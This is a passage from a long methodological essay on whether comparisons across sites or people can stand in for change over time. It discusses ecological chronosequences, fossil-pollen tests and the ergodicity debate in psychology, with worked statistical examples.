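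Fluctuations that affect many fields at once might explain the result for richness. Knops and colleagues report that the number of species in a half-square-meter plot at Cedar Creek fluctuated between 6.1 and 7.3 over 23 years. If the number of species changes little with a field's age but varies this much between surveys, a curve drawn from the 1983 survey will predict the next change badly. In the dune forest, the increase with age was probably large enough to outweigh such fluctuations. If this explanation is right, no list of trustworthy variables will hold everywhere, because a variable's reliability depends on how strongly age affects it compared with other influences.

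### A test with fossil pollen

*Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity* (Blois, Williams and colleagues, 2013) tests the other form of the method, which uses differences in climate instead of differences in age. It uses pollen from lake sediments across eastern North America, which records the plants that grew near each lake over the past 21,000 years.

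With the pollen, researchers can compare two lakes at the same date, or one lake at two dates, to see how differences in plants relate to differences in climate. If the climates of two lakes differ by 5°C and half of their plants differ, space-for-time substitution predicts that half of the plants around one lake will change when its own climate changes by 5°C. Blois and colleagues built some models from comparisons across space and others from comparisons through time, then tested how well each kind predicted changes through time.

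Predictions from the spatial models were about 72 percent as accurate as those from the temporal models. If the temporal models had scored 0.50 on some scale, the spatial ones would have scored 0.36. Sakai (2013), in *Understanding the past and predicting the future*, a University of Wisconsin news article, instead describes the 72 percent as the share of variation that the spatial model explained, which would be a different and possibly much stronger result.

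To get this result, Blois and colleagues had to select subsets of their data in which the climate differences across space and through time covered a similar range. The spatial models performed poorly in the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, when the climate at any one place changed little compared with the differences between places. The models also predicted how much the plant community changed, which is easier than predicting which plants replace one another.

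Good results over thousands of years may not carry over to rapid change, because plants need time to respond. Let $x$ be the temperature, let $\beta x$ be the state that the vegetation would eventually reach at that temperature, and let $\tau$ be the time it takes to adjust:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{\beta x-y}{\tau}.$$

If the temperature $x$ rises steadily at a rate $v$, the vegetation eventually follows it with a delay, and its state $y$ becomes $\beta(x-v\tau)$, which is the state suited to a climate $v\tau$ degrees cooler. For a forest that needs a century to adjust ($\tau = 100$ years), warming of 5°C over 10,000 years produces a lag of only 0.05°C, and a spatial comparison predicts the forest's state almost perfectly. If the climate warms by 3°C in one century and continues at that rate, the lag approaches 3°C, and the same comparison greatly exaggerates how much the forest will have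 changed.

Short delays help to explain why space-for-time substitution worked in the Florida Everglades. In *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, Banet and Trexler (2013) predicted how populations of bluefin killifish would respond when the water dried up. Models built from differences between sites did about as well as models built from records over time, and sometimes better. The models worked best within the range of conditions in the original data. Comparing their result with other studies, Banet and Trexler suggest that the method works best where organisms respond quickly, species differ little from site to site and the sites are well connected.

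The last of these conditions seems to conflict with the worry that units influence one another. Connections help when they let fish return quickly after a drought, because the number of fish at a site then reflects its present water level more than its past. They do harm in a chronosequence when older woods seed newly abandoned fields, because the head start gives those fields a different history from the older sites.

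### Sites chosen because they fit

A more basic objection remains despite these successes, which is that ecologists may have chosen sites because they seemed to fit a sequence. An ecologist who already believes that grass gives way to pine and then oak will tend to see a grassy field as a typical young site and an oak wood as a typical old one. An eighty-year-old field still covered in grass looks like an exception, so the ecologist leaves it out.

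Even a little freedom of choice can create a sequence out of nothing. Suppose that every field has an equal chance of carrying grass, pine or oak, whatever its age. If the ecologist picks one young, one middle-aged and one old field at random, the chance of finding grass, pine and oak in that order is 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. If ten fields of each age are available and the ecologist may choose among them, the chance of being able to assemble the expected sequence is

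$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\right)^3\approx 0.95.$$

Johnson and Miyanishi searched for "chronosequence" and "succession" together and found 249 publications from 2000 to 2007, most of which did not test their assumptions. The usual justification was at best that the sites had a similar substrate or position in the landscape. Science 2.0's *Rethinking the way we study ecological succession* quotes Johnson and Miyanishi asking that all such studies provide strong tests of their assumptions and that textbooks drop the classic examples.

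Walker and colleagues reply that these are reasons to do the work better, and that dismissing the method entirely would hold back research on slow processes. Their guidelines call for at least one independent check of the time series, several plots within each stage (placed at random where possible), and repeated visits to the same plots. The independent check and the repeated visits address the objection directly, since an ecologist may find a stump or a change between surveys that contradicts the expected sequence. Random plots help less, because they show how much the vegetation varies within a chosen site but cannot correct a biased choice of site. To avoid that bias, an ecologist would have to draw the sites at random from a full list of places with known starting dates, before looking at what grows there.

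Walker and colleagues also defend the chronosequence as a *null model*, an assumption that later observations can confirm or refute. Researchers studying sand dunes, for example, first assumed that succession followed a single line, but when they tested this they found a network of branching paths. A mistaken chronosequence can be useful in this way only if somebody tests it, and most of the publications that Johnson and Miyanishi counted had not tested theirs.

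## The case for following each person or unit separately

An ecologist who doubts a chronosequence can look for traces of a site's past, such as a pine stump under the oaks. A psychologist has no such traces in a one-time survey of a thousand people, so the obvious remedy is to measure the same person many times. Some psychologists think that only repeated measurements of a person can support a claim about that person.

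Peter Molenaar made this argument in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). ("Idiographic" means concerned with the individual case.) Molenaar later described a "data box" of scores, in which a survey of many people and a diary of one person are slices at right angles. The slices share only one person's answers on one day, so a pattern in the survey need not appear in the diary. Standard methods such as regression and factor analysis pool scores across people, treating them as interchangeable, and so describe a population. Molenaar argues that the results apply to a single person only if the process is ergodic, which requires stationarity and homogeneity, and that most psychological processes are not ergodic.

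He does not give up on general laws. Hamaker and Schuurman explain that researchers can test a law about every person by studying people one at a time and checking whether the same result recurs, which an average cannot show. In their example, which draws on a 1993 study of schoolchildren, most children who put more effort into a task did better and then felt more in control. Feeling in control led some of them to work harder and others to relax. The average effect of feeling in control on effort could be near zero, which would be wrong for both groups, and the two groups would need different help from a teacher.

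### Fast typists and hurried typists

The standard illustration, from Ellen Hamaker, is typing. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because experienced typists are both quick and accurate, but any one typist who speeds up makes more errors.

Suppose three typists have comfortable speeds of 40, 60 and 80 words a minute, at which they make 12, 8 and 4 errors a page. Each makes 3 more errors a page for every 10 words a minute above their own comfortable speed. A manager who only compares the typists at their comfortable speeds sees errors fall by 2 a page for every extra 10 words a minute. The manager would therefore expect the slowest typist to make 8 errors a page at 60 words a minute, but that typist would make 18.

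*Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* attributes the reversal to a third variable, typing ability, which differs between people but stays the same when one person hurries. Comparing typists is still useful for purposes such as hiring, since the faster applicant will probably make fewer errors too. But it is a mistake to use such a comparison to predict what happens when one person changes.

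This example contains both Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy, which are easy to confuse. *Simpson's paradox* is a pattern in data in which the trend within subgroups, here each typist's own record, differs from the trend in the combined data or even reverses it. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of applying a result about a group to the individuals in it. A manager who has seen both trends has observed the paradox without committing the fallacy. Someone can also commit the fallacy when the trends agree, reaching a true conclusion that the evidence did not support.

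A real survey is messier than this, because it catches some typists on a hurried day and others on a slow one. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, examines how a survey's correlation $\rho$ mixes the two relations:

$$\rho=\sqrt{b_x b_y}\;\rho_B+\sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}\;\rho_W.$$

Here $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the shares of the variance in $x$ and $y$ that come from stable differences between people. $\rho_B$ is the correlation between people's long-run averages, and $\rho_W$ is the correlation between their temporary departures from those averages.

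The two weights can add up to less than one, so the result need not lie between $\rho_B$ and $\rho_W$. Hamaker, in *cross sectional correlation*, a companion page to the article, gives an example in which stable differences make up 10 percent of the variance in one variable and 90 percent in the other. Each weight is then 0.3. With $\rho_B=0.5$ and $\rho_W=0.32$, the survey's correlation is about 0.25, lower than either. Half the people in this imaginary population have a correlation of 0.8 in their own records and the other half 0.2, so the average person's correlation is 0.5. (The pooled $\rho_W$ is lower because people with larger swings count for more in it.) The survey's correlation is about half the average person's but has the same sign, so there is no reversal to alert researchers to the difference.

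### Six samples read in both directions

Fisher and colleagues measured how large such differences are in practice. They used six published datasets from the United States and the Netherlands, each with many measurements of every person.

In the first sample, 43 people with an anxiety disorder or depression and 35 healthy people rated their moods and behavior by phone four times a day for a month. The second came from a sleep laboratory and contained about 925 readings each of heart rate and its variation with breathing from 69 people. In the third, 83 people with personality disorders kept a daily diary for about three months. In the fourth and fifth, 63 and 64 people answered questions up to ten times a day for six days before starting treatment in a clinical trial. In the sixth, volunteers in a Dutch project filled in a diary three times a day for 30 days.

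To compare individuals with groups, Fisher and colleagues used the same data twice, once as each person's diary and once as surveys, each made up of everyone's first, second or *n*th observation. In the first sample, they randomly chose occasions from the longer diaries, which gave 78 diaries and 78 surveys of the same 78 people. Only the sixth sample had clearly unequal numbers, with 535 diaries and 85 surveys of 58 people each.

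They then calculated the correlation between two measures in each diary and each survey. The table gives the average correlation for each pair, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Sample | Measures | Within persons | Across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| 1 | Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| 1 | Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
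| 2 | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| 3 | Positive and negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| 4 | Positive and negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| 5 | Positive and negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| 6 | Calm positive and negative mood | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| 6 | Excited positive and negative mood | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

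Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine pairs as agreeing on average: samples 3, 4 and 5, and excited moods in sample 6. Heart rate also appears to agree, but its within-person correlation shrank to −0.18 after they removed the part of each reading that earlier readings could predict.

The largest gaps are in sample 1, and the original researchers probably widened them by recruiting both patients and healthy people. Patients tend to score higher than healthy people on every symptom, which is enough to make depressed mood and worry correlate across people. By Hamaker's formula, a within-person correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.71 in a survey if stable differences between people make up 60 percent of the variance in both measures and people's averages correlate at 0.92. A survey of patients alone might have produced correlations closer to those in the diaries.

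Even so, the individual results matter for treatment. The correlation between worry and depressed mood ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. Fear and avoidance were unrelated in some people, although the standard treatment for phobias assumes that facing a feared situation will reduce the fear. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether these people fail to respond to that treatment.

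### What "two to four times" compares

The study's best-known result is that the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. These figures are ratios between the standard deviations of correlations in the table, and they don't measure how much people's moods vary. For depressed mood and worry, correlations from different people's diaries have a standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.08 for correlations from different surveys, a ratio of 2.75. Over the nine pairs the ratio ran from about 2.1 to 4, so the ratio of variances, which are squared standard deviations, would run from about 4 to 16.

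The surveys in sample 1 all contain the same 78 people, so their correlations differ only because those people's moods change from one occasion to another. Each diary comes from a different person, and some of the spread in the diaries' correlations is chance. A correlation from $n$ independent readings has a standard error of roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 for $r=0.40$ and 130 readings, a third of the observed spread of 0.22. Removing the dependence between successive readings reduces the observed spread only to 0.21. Most of it therefore seems to come from real differences between people, or from changes within them during the month, and either would violate ergodicity.

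Fisher and colleagues add that a range that should contain 99.7 percent of correlations according to the group data contains only 68 percent of individual ones. That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because a survey's margin of error reflects how precisely the survey measured its own correlation, not how much individuals vary. Still, a reader who sees a correlation of 0.71 with a narrow margin could easily conclude that most people are near 0.71, and the diaries show that they are not. Hamaker and Ryan criticized the study in the same journal, and Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia discussed the instability of cross-sectional estimates over time in *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*.

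The study's results for single variables are weaker evidence than its correlations. Averages within persons and across persons were statistically equivalent for 14 of 15 variables, but they had to be close because both came largely from the same numbers. The individual standard deviations were 3.8 to 13.2 times as large as the group ones. For depressed mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, the group standard deviation is only 2.77, which is far too small to be the spread among people in a sample of patients and healthy volunteers. It appears to be the spread among the surveys' averages. The average of 83 scores fluctuates about $\sqrt{83}\approx 9.1$ times less than a single score, and the ratios in sample 3, which has 83 people, are 9.1 and 9.3. The match is looser in the other samples, but ratios of this size would arise even if everybody were alike.

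Other studies that measured the same people repeatedly also found differences between individuals. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* cites a study of 30 individuals in which the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that group analyses apply to individuals only "on rare occasions". They analyzed each person's repeated answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five", the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe differences in personality, and did not find the same number of dimensions in everyone.

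### How often researchers skip the check

Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, searched a year of articles in three highly cited journals for statements that applied group results to individuals without testing whether this was justified. They found such statements in the vast majority. Cognitive psychology did worst, as they had predicted, because its researchers usually make claims about mechanisms that everyone shares. The study did not measure how often the untested conclusions were wrong.

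McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, showed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers a typical claim of the form "people judged X as better than Y". Most respondents thought the claim was meant to describe most of the study's participants, and that it should if it was to support a theory about individual minds. Yet McManus and colleagues found published claims that fitted only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one.

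A claim based on averages can even be false for every person in the group. Suppose one person rates three options A, B and C at 9, 1 and 5, and another rates them at 3, 8 and 1. The average ratings are 6, 4.5 and 3, which rank A above B and B above C, but neither person ranks them in that order.

McManus and colleagues propose that experimenters show every participant all the conditions, where possible, and report how many participants follow the claimed pattern. Speelman and McGann (2020) had called for the same kind of count in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness*. The count lets an experimenter test whether the effect occurs in more than half the population, which is a different question from whether the average is above zero. Using a separate group for each condition cannot provide this count and can also mislead. In a 1999 experiment by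 Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated 221. The ratings were higher for 9, presumably because each group compared its number with different ones. McManus and colleagues accept separate groups where comparing conditions within each person is impractical, as in many trials of interventions, or where the question is how two populations differ.

Counting the people who show an effect can also mislead if each person gives only one answer per condition. If an effect is identical in everyone, but the random error in each person's difference score has a standard deviation three times the size of the effect, about 37 percent of participants will appear to show the opposite effect. McManus and colleagues ran four experiments to rule out several explanations of this kind for their own findings, but a reliable count generally needs repeated measurements of each person.

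Brain research faces the same problem, and its data cost more to collect. In *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Mattoni and colleagues (2025) point out that many theories describe how activity in one person's brain produces that person's behavior, while most studies average over brains or compare them. They suggest that most of the processes involved are neither homogeneous nor stationary, though this is their judgment as reviewers, not a count of tested cases. They recommend precision imaging, which collects a lot of data from each person, as a complement to group studies. *Individual-specific precision neuroimaging of learning-related plasticity* (2025) applies this method to learning, where an average can describe a change that most learners did not undergo.

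### Where the argument goes too far

Differences between people can agree with changes within them even when a process is not ergodic, as Adolf and Fried argue in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. *Statistics is not measurement* describes differences between individuals as "uninformative" about changes within them because psychological processes are not ergodic, but the ergodic theorems do not imply this. Four of the nine pairs that Fisher and colleagues tested agreed closely on average, although people differed widely in all of them.

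Fisher and colleagues chose datasets that happened to contain enough repeated measurements, and most of these record moods over days or months, often in patients. Five out of nine is therefore not a failure rate for psychology. The results prove that a cross-section can be badly wrong about individuals and show by how much in these samples, but they cannot show how often that happens with other variables, or over the years it takes a person or a firm to develop.

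Studying each unit entirely on its own can also waste information. Take the correlation between depressed mood and worry, which averages 0.40 within persons, and suppose that people's true values vary around that average with a standard deviation $\tau$ of about 0.21. If one person's diary gives an estimate with standard error $s$, the best guess combines it with the average, giving the person's own estimate the weight

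$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

With 130 readings, $w$ is about 0.9, so the estimate rests almost entirely on the person's own diary. With 20 readings $w$ is a little over one half, and with five, about as many as the US Census survey gets from a firm, it is roughly one quarter. Data on others can therefore greatly improve the estimate for a unit with a short record. But the average to borrow is the 0.40 from other people's diaries, not the 0.71 that a one-off survey would have given.

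Analysing a long record of one unit also requires stationarity, because the unit may change. Molenaar addresses this with models whose parameters can vary over time, but each period's estimate then rests on fewer readings. No model can estimate how a unit behaves in conditions it has not yet met. A firm could log every question its staff ask a chatbot for three years and still know little about what will happen when it lets AI agents act without approval.

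## The case for equivalence under stated conditions

Adolf and Fried argue that generalizing from a group to a person does not require ergodicity. They open with an everyday example, in which doctors prescribe a drug to one patient because it beat a placebo in a comparison of two groups. When the group and individual levels disagree, researchers can sometimes identify the causes and allow for them. If the levels then agree, they are *conditionally equivalent*.

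The term comes from Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures*, who explain it with three signs of anxiety: nervousness, trembling and sweating. Anxious people should show more of all three than calm people, and any one person should show more of all three on anxious days. But a patient with Parkinson's disease trembles when calm, everyone sweats in a hot summer, and anxiety may vary more among men than among women. A researcher who allows for all this may find the same pattern in a survey as in a diary. In symbols, the condition is

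$$\theta_B \mid u_B \;=\; \theta_W \mid u_W .$$

Here $\theta_B$ and $\theta_W$ are the same quantities estimated between people and within one person, respectively. The term $u_B$ stands for features found only between people, such as sex, and $u_W$ for features found only over time, such as a trend.

Voelkle and colleagues describe a continuum from complete independence of between-person and within-person relationships to full equivalence. The simulations in *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) illustrate the independent end. The height and weight example in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* is closer to equivalence, since tall people tend to be heavier and a growing child gains weight. The rates may still differ, because a child who grows a centimeter may not gain as much weight as the difference between two adults whose heights are a centimeter apart.

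Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), who warn against generalizing from groups to individuals in *Ecological fallacy*, write that only ergodicity makes it safe, but they also allow it where researchers have established that the particular result is identical at both levels. The second condition is much easier to meet, because a correlation can be the same at both levels even when the averages differ.

### What random assignment adds

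Adolf and Fried point out that researchers can also create the conditions through the design of a study. Suppose patient $i$ would score $Y_i(1)$ with a drug and $Y_i(0)$ without it. Nobody can observe both scores at the same time. But if a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the two groups will on average be alike in age, genes and habits, including those that nobody measured. The expected difference between the groups is then

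$$E[Y\mid \text{drug}]-E[Y\mid \text{placebo}]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is an average of effects within individual patients. Comparing people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug would not generally give this average.

Adolf and Fried claim only that the effect holds within the average person, provided that it is stable over time. This average may not fit any actual patient. Researchers also cannot randomly assign age to forests, and age is the variable that matters most in a chronosequence.

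### How much agreement the controls recover

Voelkle and colleagues first tried their method on simulated data for 100 people on 80 occasions. They compared each person's record with the cross-section at each occasion, making 8,000 comparisons. When everyone followed the same stable process, 0.4 percent of the comparisons showed a difference at the 1 percent significance level, no more than chance would produce. They then added one complication at a time.

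| Complication | Comparisons that differed | After allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading depends on the last | 15% | 0.8% |
| Two groups with different variances | 37% | 1.1% |
| Steady upward trend | 90% | 0.9% |
| 30-day cycle | 15% | 1.7% |

The first row probably reflects false alarms more than real disagreement. The simulated people in it are still all alike and stable, but the uncorrected test treats 80 correlated readings as independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, the average of 80 readings is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones.

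Equivalence was harder to find in real data. In the German COGITO study, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties rated how attentive, interested and alert they felt at the start of 100 daily sessions. Voelkle and colleagues compared each person's ratings over time with everyone's ratings in each session, and only two of the 10,100 comparisons showed no significant difference. After they subtracted each person's own average, 31 percent showed no significant difference. Allowing for dependence on the previous session raised this to 42 percent, and analyzing men and women separately raised it to 53 percent for men and 54 percent for women.

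These percentages count a comparison as equivalent whenever the test finds no difference, and smaller samples make a real difference easier to miss. Separating the sexes cut each cross-section from about 100 people to about 50, which alone would increase the standard error of a comparison with a 100-day record by about 22 percent if readings were independent. Some of the last improvement may therefore come from the smaller samples rather than from any difference between men and women.

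The biggest improvement came from subtracting each person's average, which is impossible with a single survey. This supports much of what Fisher and colleagues wanted. They had asked researchers to test explicitly whether results for individuals and groups agree, and Adolf and Fried acknowledge that Fisher and colleagues had briefly mentioned the possibility of a continuum. Testing conditional equivalence required the kind of long individual records that Fisher and colleagues recommend. The benefit comes later, if what researchers learn from these records lets them use a survey to study other people.

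Applying a group result to one person requires knowing in advance whether it fits that person. One woman in COGITO never matched the cross-section, while another matched it at nearly every session, and the difference was visible only in their long records. Voelkle and colleagues mention another analysis in which aspects of well-being reliably predicted how far a person's pattern of moods diverged from the group's. If such predictors hold up in new samples, a short questionnaire could show when a group result is likely to mislead.

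### Two slopes from the same data

There is a simpler method for studying how one variable changes with another. Suppose three firms each report, in a quiet month and a busy month, how many of ten routine tasks they gave to AI ($x$) and how their customers rated them ($y$).

| Firm | Quiet month ($x$, $y$) | Busy month ($x$, $y$) | Average ($x$, $y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
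| B | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 2, 7 | 4, 5 | 3, 6 |

The analyst first calculates each firm's average $\bar x_i$, then subtracts it from each monthly figure, and enters both parts into one regression:

$$y_{it}=a+\beta_B\,\bar x_i+\beta_W\,(x_{it}-\bar x_i)+e_{it}.$$

The between-unit slope $\beta_B$ is 2, because firms that delegate one more task on average have ratings 2 points higher. The within-unit slope $\beta_W$ is −1, because each firm loses a point for every extra task it delegates. An analyst who ignores which firm each figure came from gets a blend. Differences between the firms' averages make up 40 percent of the variation in $x$, and differences between months make up 60 percent, so the pooled slope is

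$$0.4\cdot 2+0.6\cdot(-1)=0.2,$$

which describes neither relation. A survey in a single month is no safer. If all three firms are having a quiet month, the slope is 2. If A and B are busy while C is quiet, it is −1.

To test whether the slopes are equal, the analyst can rewrite the regression as

$$y_{it}=a+\beta_W\,x_{it}+(\beta_B-\beta_W)\,\bar x_i+e_{it}.$$

The coefficient on the firm's average is now the difference between the slopes, here 3, and its standard error measures how precisely the data determine it. With real data, the model also needs an error term for each firm, because readings from the same firm resemble one another. A nonsignificant difference does not prove that the slopes are equal. If the estimate is 0.3 with a margin of error of 1.2, a true difference of 1.5 remains plausible. *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media* recommends defining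 a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The analyst can then check whether the whole interval around the estimate lies inside that region.

A difference in management quality may explain the gap. Suppose that this quality, $m$, is 1, 2 and 3 in firms A, B and C. Every figure in the table then fits $y=3m-x$. Well-managed firms get better ratings and also delegate more, so comparing firms hides the fact that delegation lowers ratings. We can't confirm this explanation with these three firms, because no two of them have the same $m$. A fourth firm could help. If it has $m=2$, delegates three tasks on average and has an average rating of 3, comparing it with firm B gives a slope of −1, the same as within each firm. To check for this conditional equivalence, the analyst needs units with the same $m$ but different $x$.

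### Predicted and measured growth in a tropical dry forest

Ecologists can combine the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. *Cambios temporales y espaciales en la estructura y diversidad de la vegetación* (Mora Ardila, 2015) covers nine cattle pastures and three old forests near Chamela, on Mexico's Pacific coast. Farmers had abandoned the pastures up to twelve years earlier. Mora Ardila and colleagues counted and measured the woody plants in 2004, 2007 and 2010.

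From the 2004 data alone, they fitted a curve $f$ for each of six attributes against age. If a site was $t$ years old in 2004, the curve predicts that the attribute will change over the next six years by

$$f(t+6)-f(t).$$

They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the curve to 1,000 random resamples of the sites. They then calculated each site's actual change, fitted a second curve to those changes, and checked whether this curve fell within the predicted range. They also compared the remaining errors with each site's soil, surroundings and history of use.

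Age explained 60 to 97 percent of the differences among sites in 2004, but at most 57 percent of the differences in how much they changed. The curves significantly overestimated growth in mean height and in basal area, the total cross-section of the trunks. They predicted changes in species richness well and changes in species composition fairly well, but results were mixed for plant density and the evenness of species' abundances. Many ecologists would expect nearly the reverse, because the structural attributes had fitted the 2004 curves best. A close fit at one date is therefore poor evidence that a curve can predict change. The three old forests, entered as 100 years old, may also have made the fit look better than it was, since any curve that separates old forest from recent pasture explains much of the variation.

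Earlier studies often checked only whether predicted and observed rates of change were correlated, which Mora Ardila calls a coarse test. If a curve predicts gains of 2, 4 and 6 and the sites gain 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real gain.

With so few sites, the successes are weaker evidence than the failures. Simulations by the same team suggested that small samples mostly widen the predicted range, which makes a bad prediction harder to detect. The predictions of species richness could have passed partly for this reason. Some of the errors could be traced to past land use. Richness grew less than expected where farmers had cleared larger areas, and composition changed less where cattle had grazed for longer. An analyst could add these differences to the model but would need new sites to check them, because the team found them by searching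 33 site variables in only nine former pastures. Older sites also had more forest around them, so seeds from nearby trees could explain part of the apparent effect of age.

### A test that needs only two waves

Researchers can run a comparison of this kind on any set of units that they can measure twice. They use the first wave to predict each unit's next state and record the prediction before they collect the second. Recording it prevents them from choosing, after the fact, the curve or the outcome that happened to work. If $y_i$ is a unit's present value and $t_i$ its age, a suitable prediction after an interval $\Delta$ is

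$$\hat y_i=y_i+f(t_i+\Delta)-f(t_i).$$

This adds the predicted change to the unit's own starting point. Predicting $f(t_i+\Delta)$ instead can succeed for the wrong reason. A firm may be far above the curve only because it had an odd month, and its next reading will then probably be nearer the curve even if age has no effect.

The prediction must then be more accurate than, at minimum, a prediction of no change, which is hard to beat for slow processes. If the unit was also measured earlier, a prediction from its own trend is harder to beat. In the earlier example, three firms adopted AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and delegated 30, 28 and 26 percent of a task in 2026. The cross-section implies a gain of 2 percentage points a year. Suppose each firm actually gains 10 points by 2027.

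| Quantity | Predicted for 2027 | Measured in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average delegation (percent) | 30 | 38 |
| Order of the firms | earliest adopter first | earliest adopter first |
| Slope across firms (points per year of experience) | 2 | 2 |
| Gain within each firm (points) | 2 | 10 |
| Variance across firms | 4 | 4 |

The prediction misses each firm by 8 points, while "no change" misses by 10, so the cross-section is slightly more accurate. A forecast from each firm's own gain since 2025 would have been exactly right. The cross-section is useful for predicting which firm will be ahead or how far apart the firms will be, but badly misleading about the level that any of them will reach. Researchers should report which quantity it predicted well instead of giving a single verdict on the whole comparison. They should also try to find every unit from the first wave, including firms that have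 since stopped using AI.

### When the conditions no longer help

Two waves are often too few to separate the slopes properly. A unit's average over two readings still contains some temporary variation, which pulls the estimated between-unit slope toward the within-unit one. If the true slopes are 2 and −1, and the stable and temporary variances of $x$ are equal, then with $T$ independent readings per unit the estimate will tend toward

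$$\frac{2+(-1)/T}{1+1/T}.$$

That is 1 with two readings and about 1.7 with ten, so short records make the slopes look more alike than they are. The invented firms avoided the problem only because each had one month exactly as far above its average as the other was below.

Unmeasured differences can bias either slope. Subtracting a unit's average removes the effect of anything constant about it, such as a firm's location, but not the effect of causes that vary from month to month. A firm might delegate more when it is short of staff, and the shortage might also annoy its customers. Dividing the units into similar groups doesn't always help, because, as *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* points out, researchers often do not know which characteristics should define the groups. The measurements may also differ. Hamaker and Hoekstra note that survey questions tend to cover longer periods,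 such as the past month, while diary questions may cover the past day, so the two methods could give different results even when the people studied are alike.

If researchers add too many conditions, they have too few similar units left to compare. Voelkle and colleagues give the extreme case of controlling for each person's entire genetic make-up. Since people are genetically distinct, this would "explain" all the differences between them and leave nothing to compare. Far fewer conditions can cause the same problem. Ten yes-or-no conditions divide units into 1,024 groups, so a survey of 20,000 firms would have about 20 firms in each group if they were spread evenly. Twelve conditions would leave about five. Researchers therefore have to use prior theory to limit the conditions. Voelkle and colleagues accept a few candidate genes as controls where there is already reason to think they matter.

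They also suggest that future research could remove unusual people or occasions step by step to maximize equivalence. This could help find exceptions, but treating the result as evidence of equivalence would repeat the mistake of the ecologist who leaves out the grassy eighty-year-old field. Removing unusual cases will generally raise the share of matching comparisons whether or not the remaining people share a process, and only a fresh sample can distinguish the two possibilities.

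## What resurveys found about whether sites share one history

An ecologist who uses an oak wood to predict the future of a grassy field assumes that the wood was once a grassy field too. Ecologists can test this assumption at a single site using permanent plots, pollen or tree rings.

Ecologists list the plants in permanent plots, which are marked patches of ground they return to for decades, but these records start only with the first visit. The pollen record in the layered sediment of lakes and bogs goes much further back. Tree rings can reveal the conditions a tree grew up in as well as its age. For example, a spruce that starts under a thicket has narrow rings until it grows above the shrubs, and wider ones afterwards.

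Pollen and tree rings show whether an old site passed through the stages that younger sites are in today. Repeated surveys of a permanent plot on a young site show whether the site is turning into what the older sites are now. The answers can differ. For example, every birch wood in a valley may have grown up on moorland grazed by sheep, but if the sheep have since left, today's moorland may develop into something else.

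### Dunes, ponds and old fields

Textbooks long used sand dunes, ponds, land uncovered by glaciers and abandoned fields to teach succession. All four examples came from chronosequences, and Johnson and Miyanishi compared each with other kinds of evidence.

The dune ridges on the southern shore of Lake Michigan probably did not all pass through the same sequence of plants, although the textbook account, which derives from work Henry Cowles published in 1899, implies that they did. In that account, annuals grow nearest the water, followed by grasses, cottonwoods, pines and oaks on progressively older ridges. But the annuals grow where winter waves sweep the beach bare, and grasses never replace them there. Cottonwood seedlings need wet hollows close to the water table and rarely succeed on a dune that grass already holds. Sand later piles up around the young trees, which keep growing through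 it, so a ridge of cottonwoods was probably never a ridge of grass. The ecologist Olson dated the dunes in the 1950s and found that dunes of the same age had very different vegetation, depending on their position and past disturbance. Lichter later sowed and planted supposedly late species, including white pine and red oak, on young dunes with hardly any soil, and they established themselves.

The pond example came from the rings of vegetation around open water, with floating plants in the middle, then reeds, sedges, shrubs and finally forest. Ecologists inferred that each ring replaces the one inside it as a pond fills in and becomes forest. At Myrtle Lake in Minnesota, Heinselman reconstructed the actual history from layers of peat. The bog had spread outward over the surrounding land and the water table had risen, leaving the lake open at a higher level. Walker (not the later defender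 of chronosequences) studied pollen from British basins and found too many different transitions to pick out a preferred sequence.

Pollen also showed that the cattails in the dune ponds near Lake Michigan arrived late. The oldest pond had none for 95 percent of its 3,000 years.

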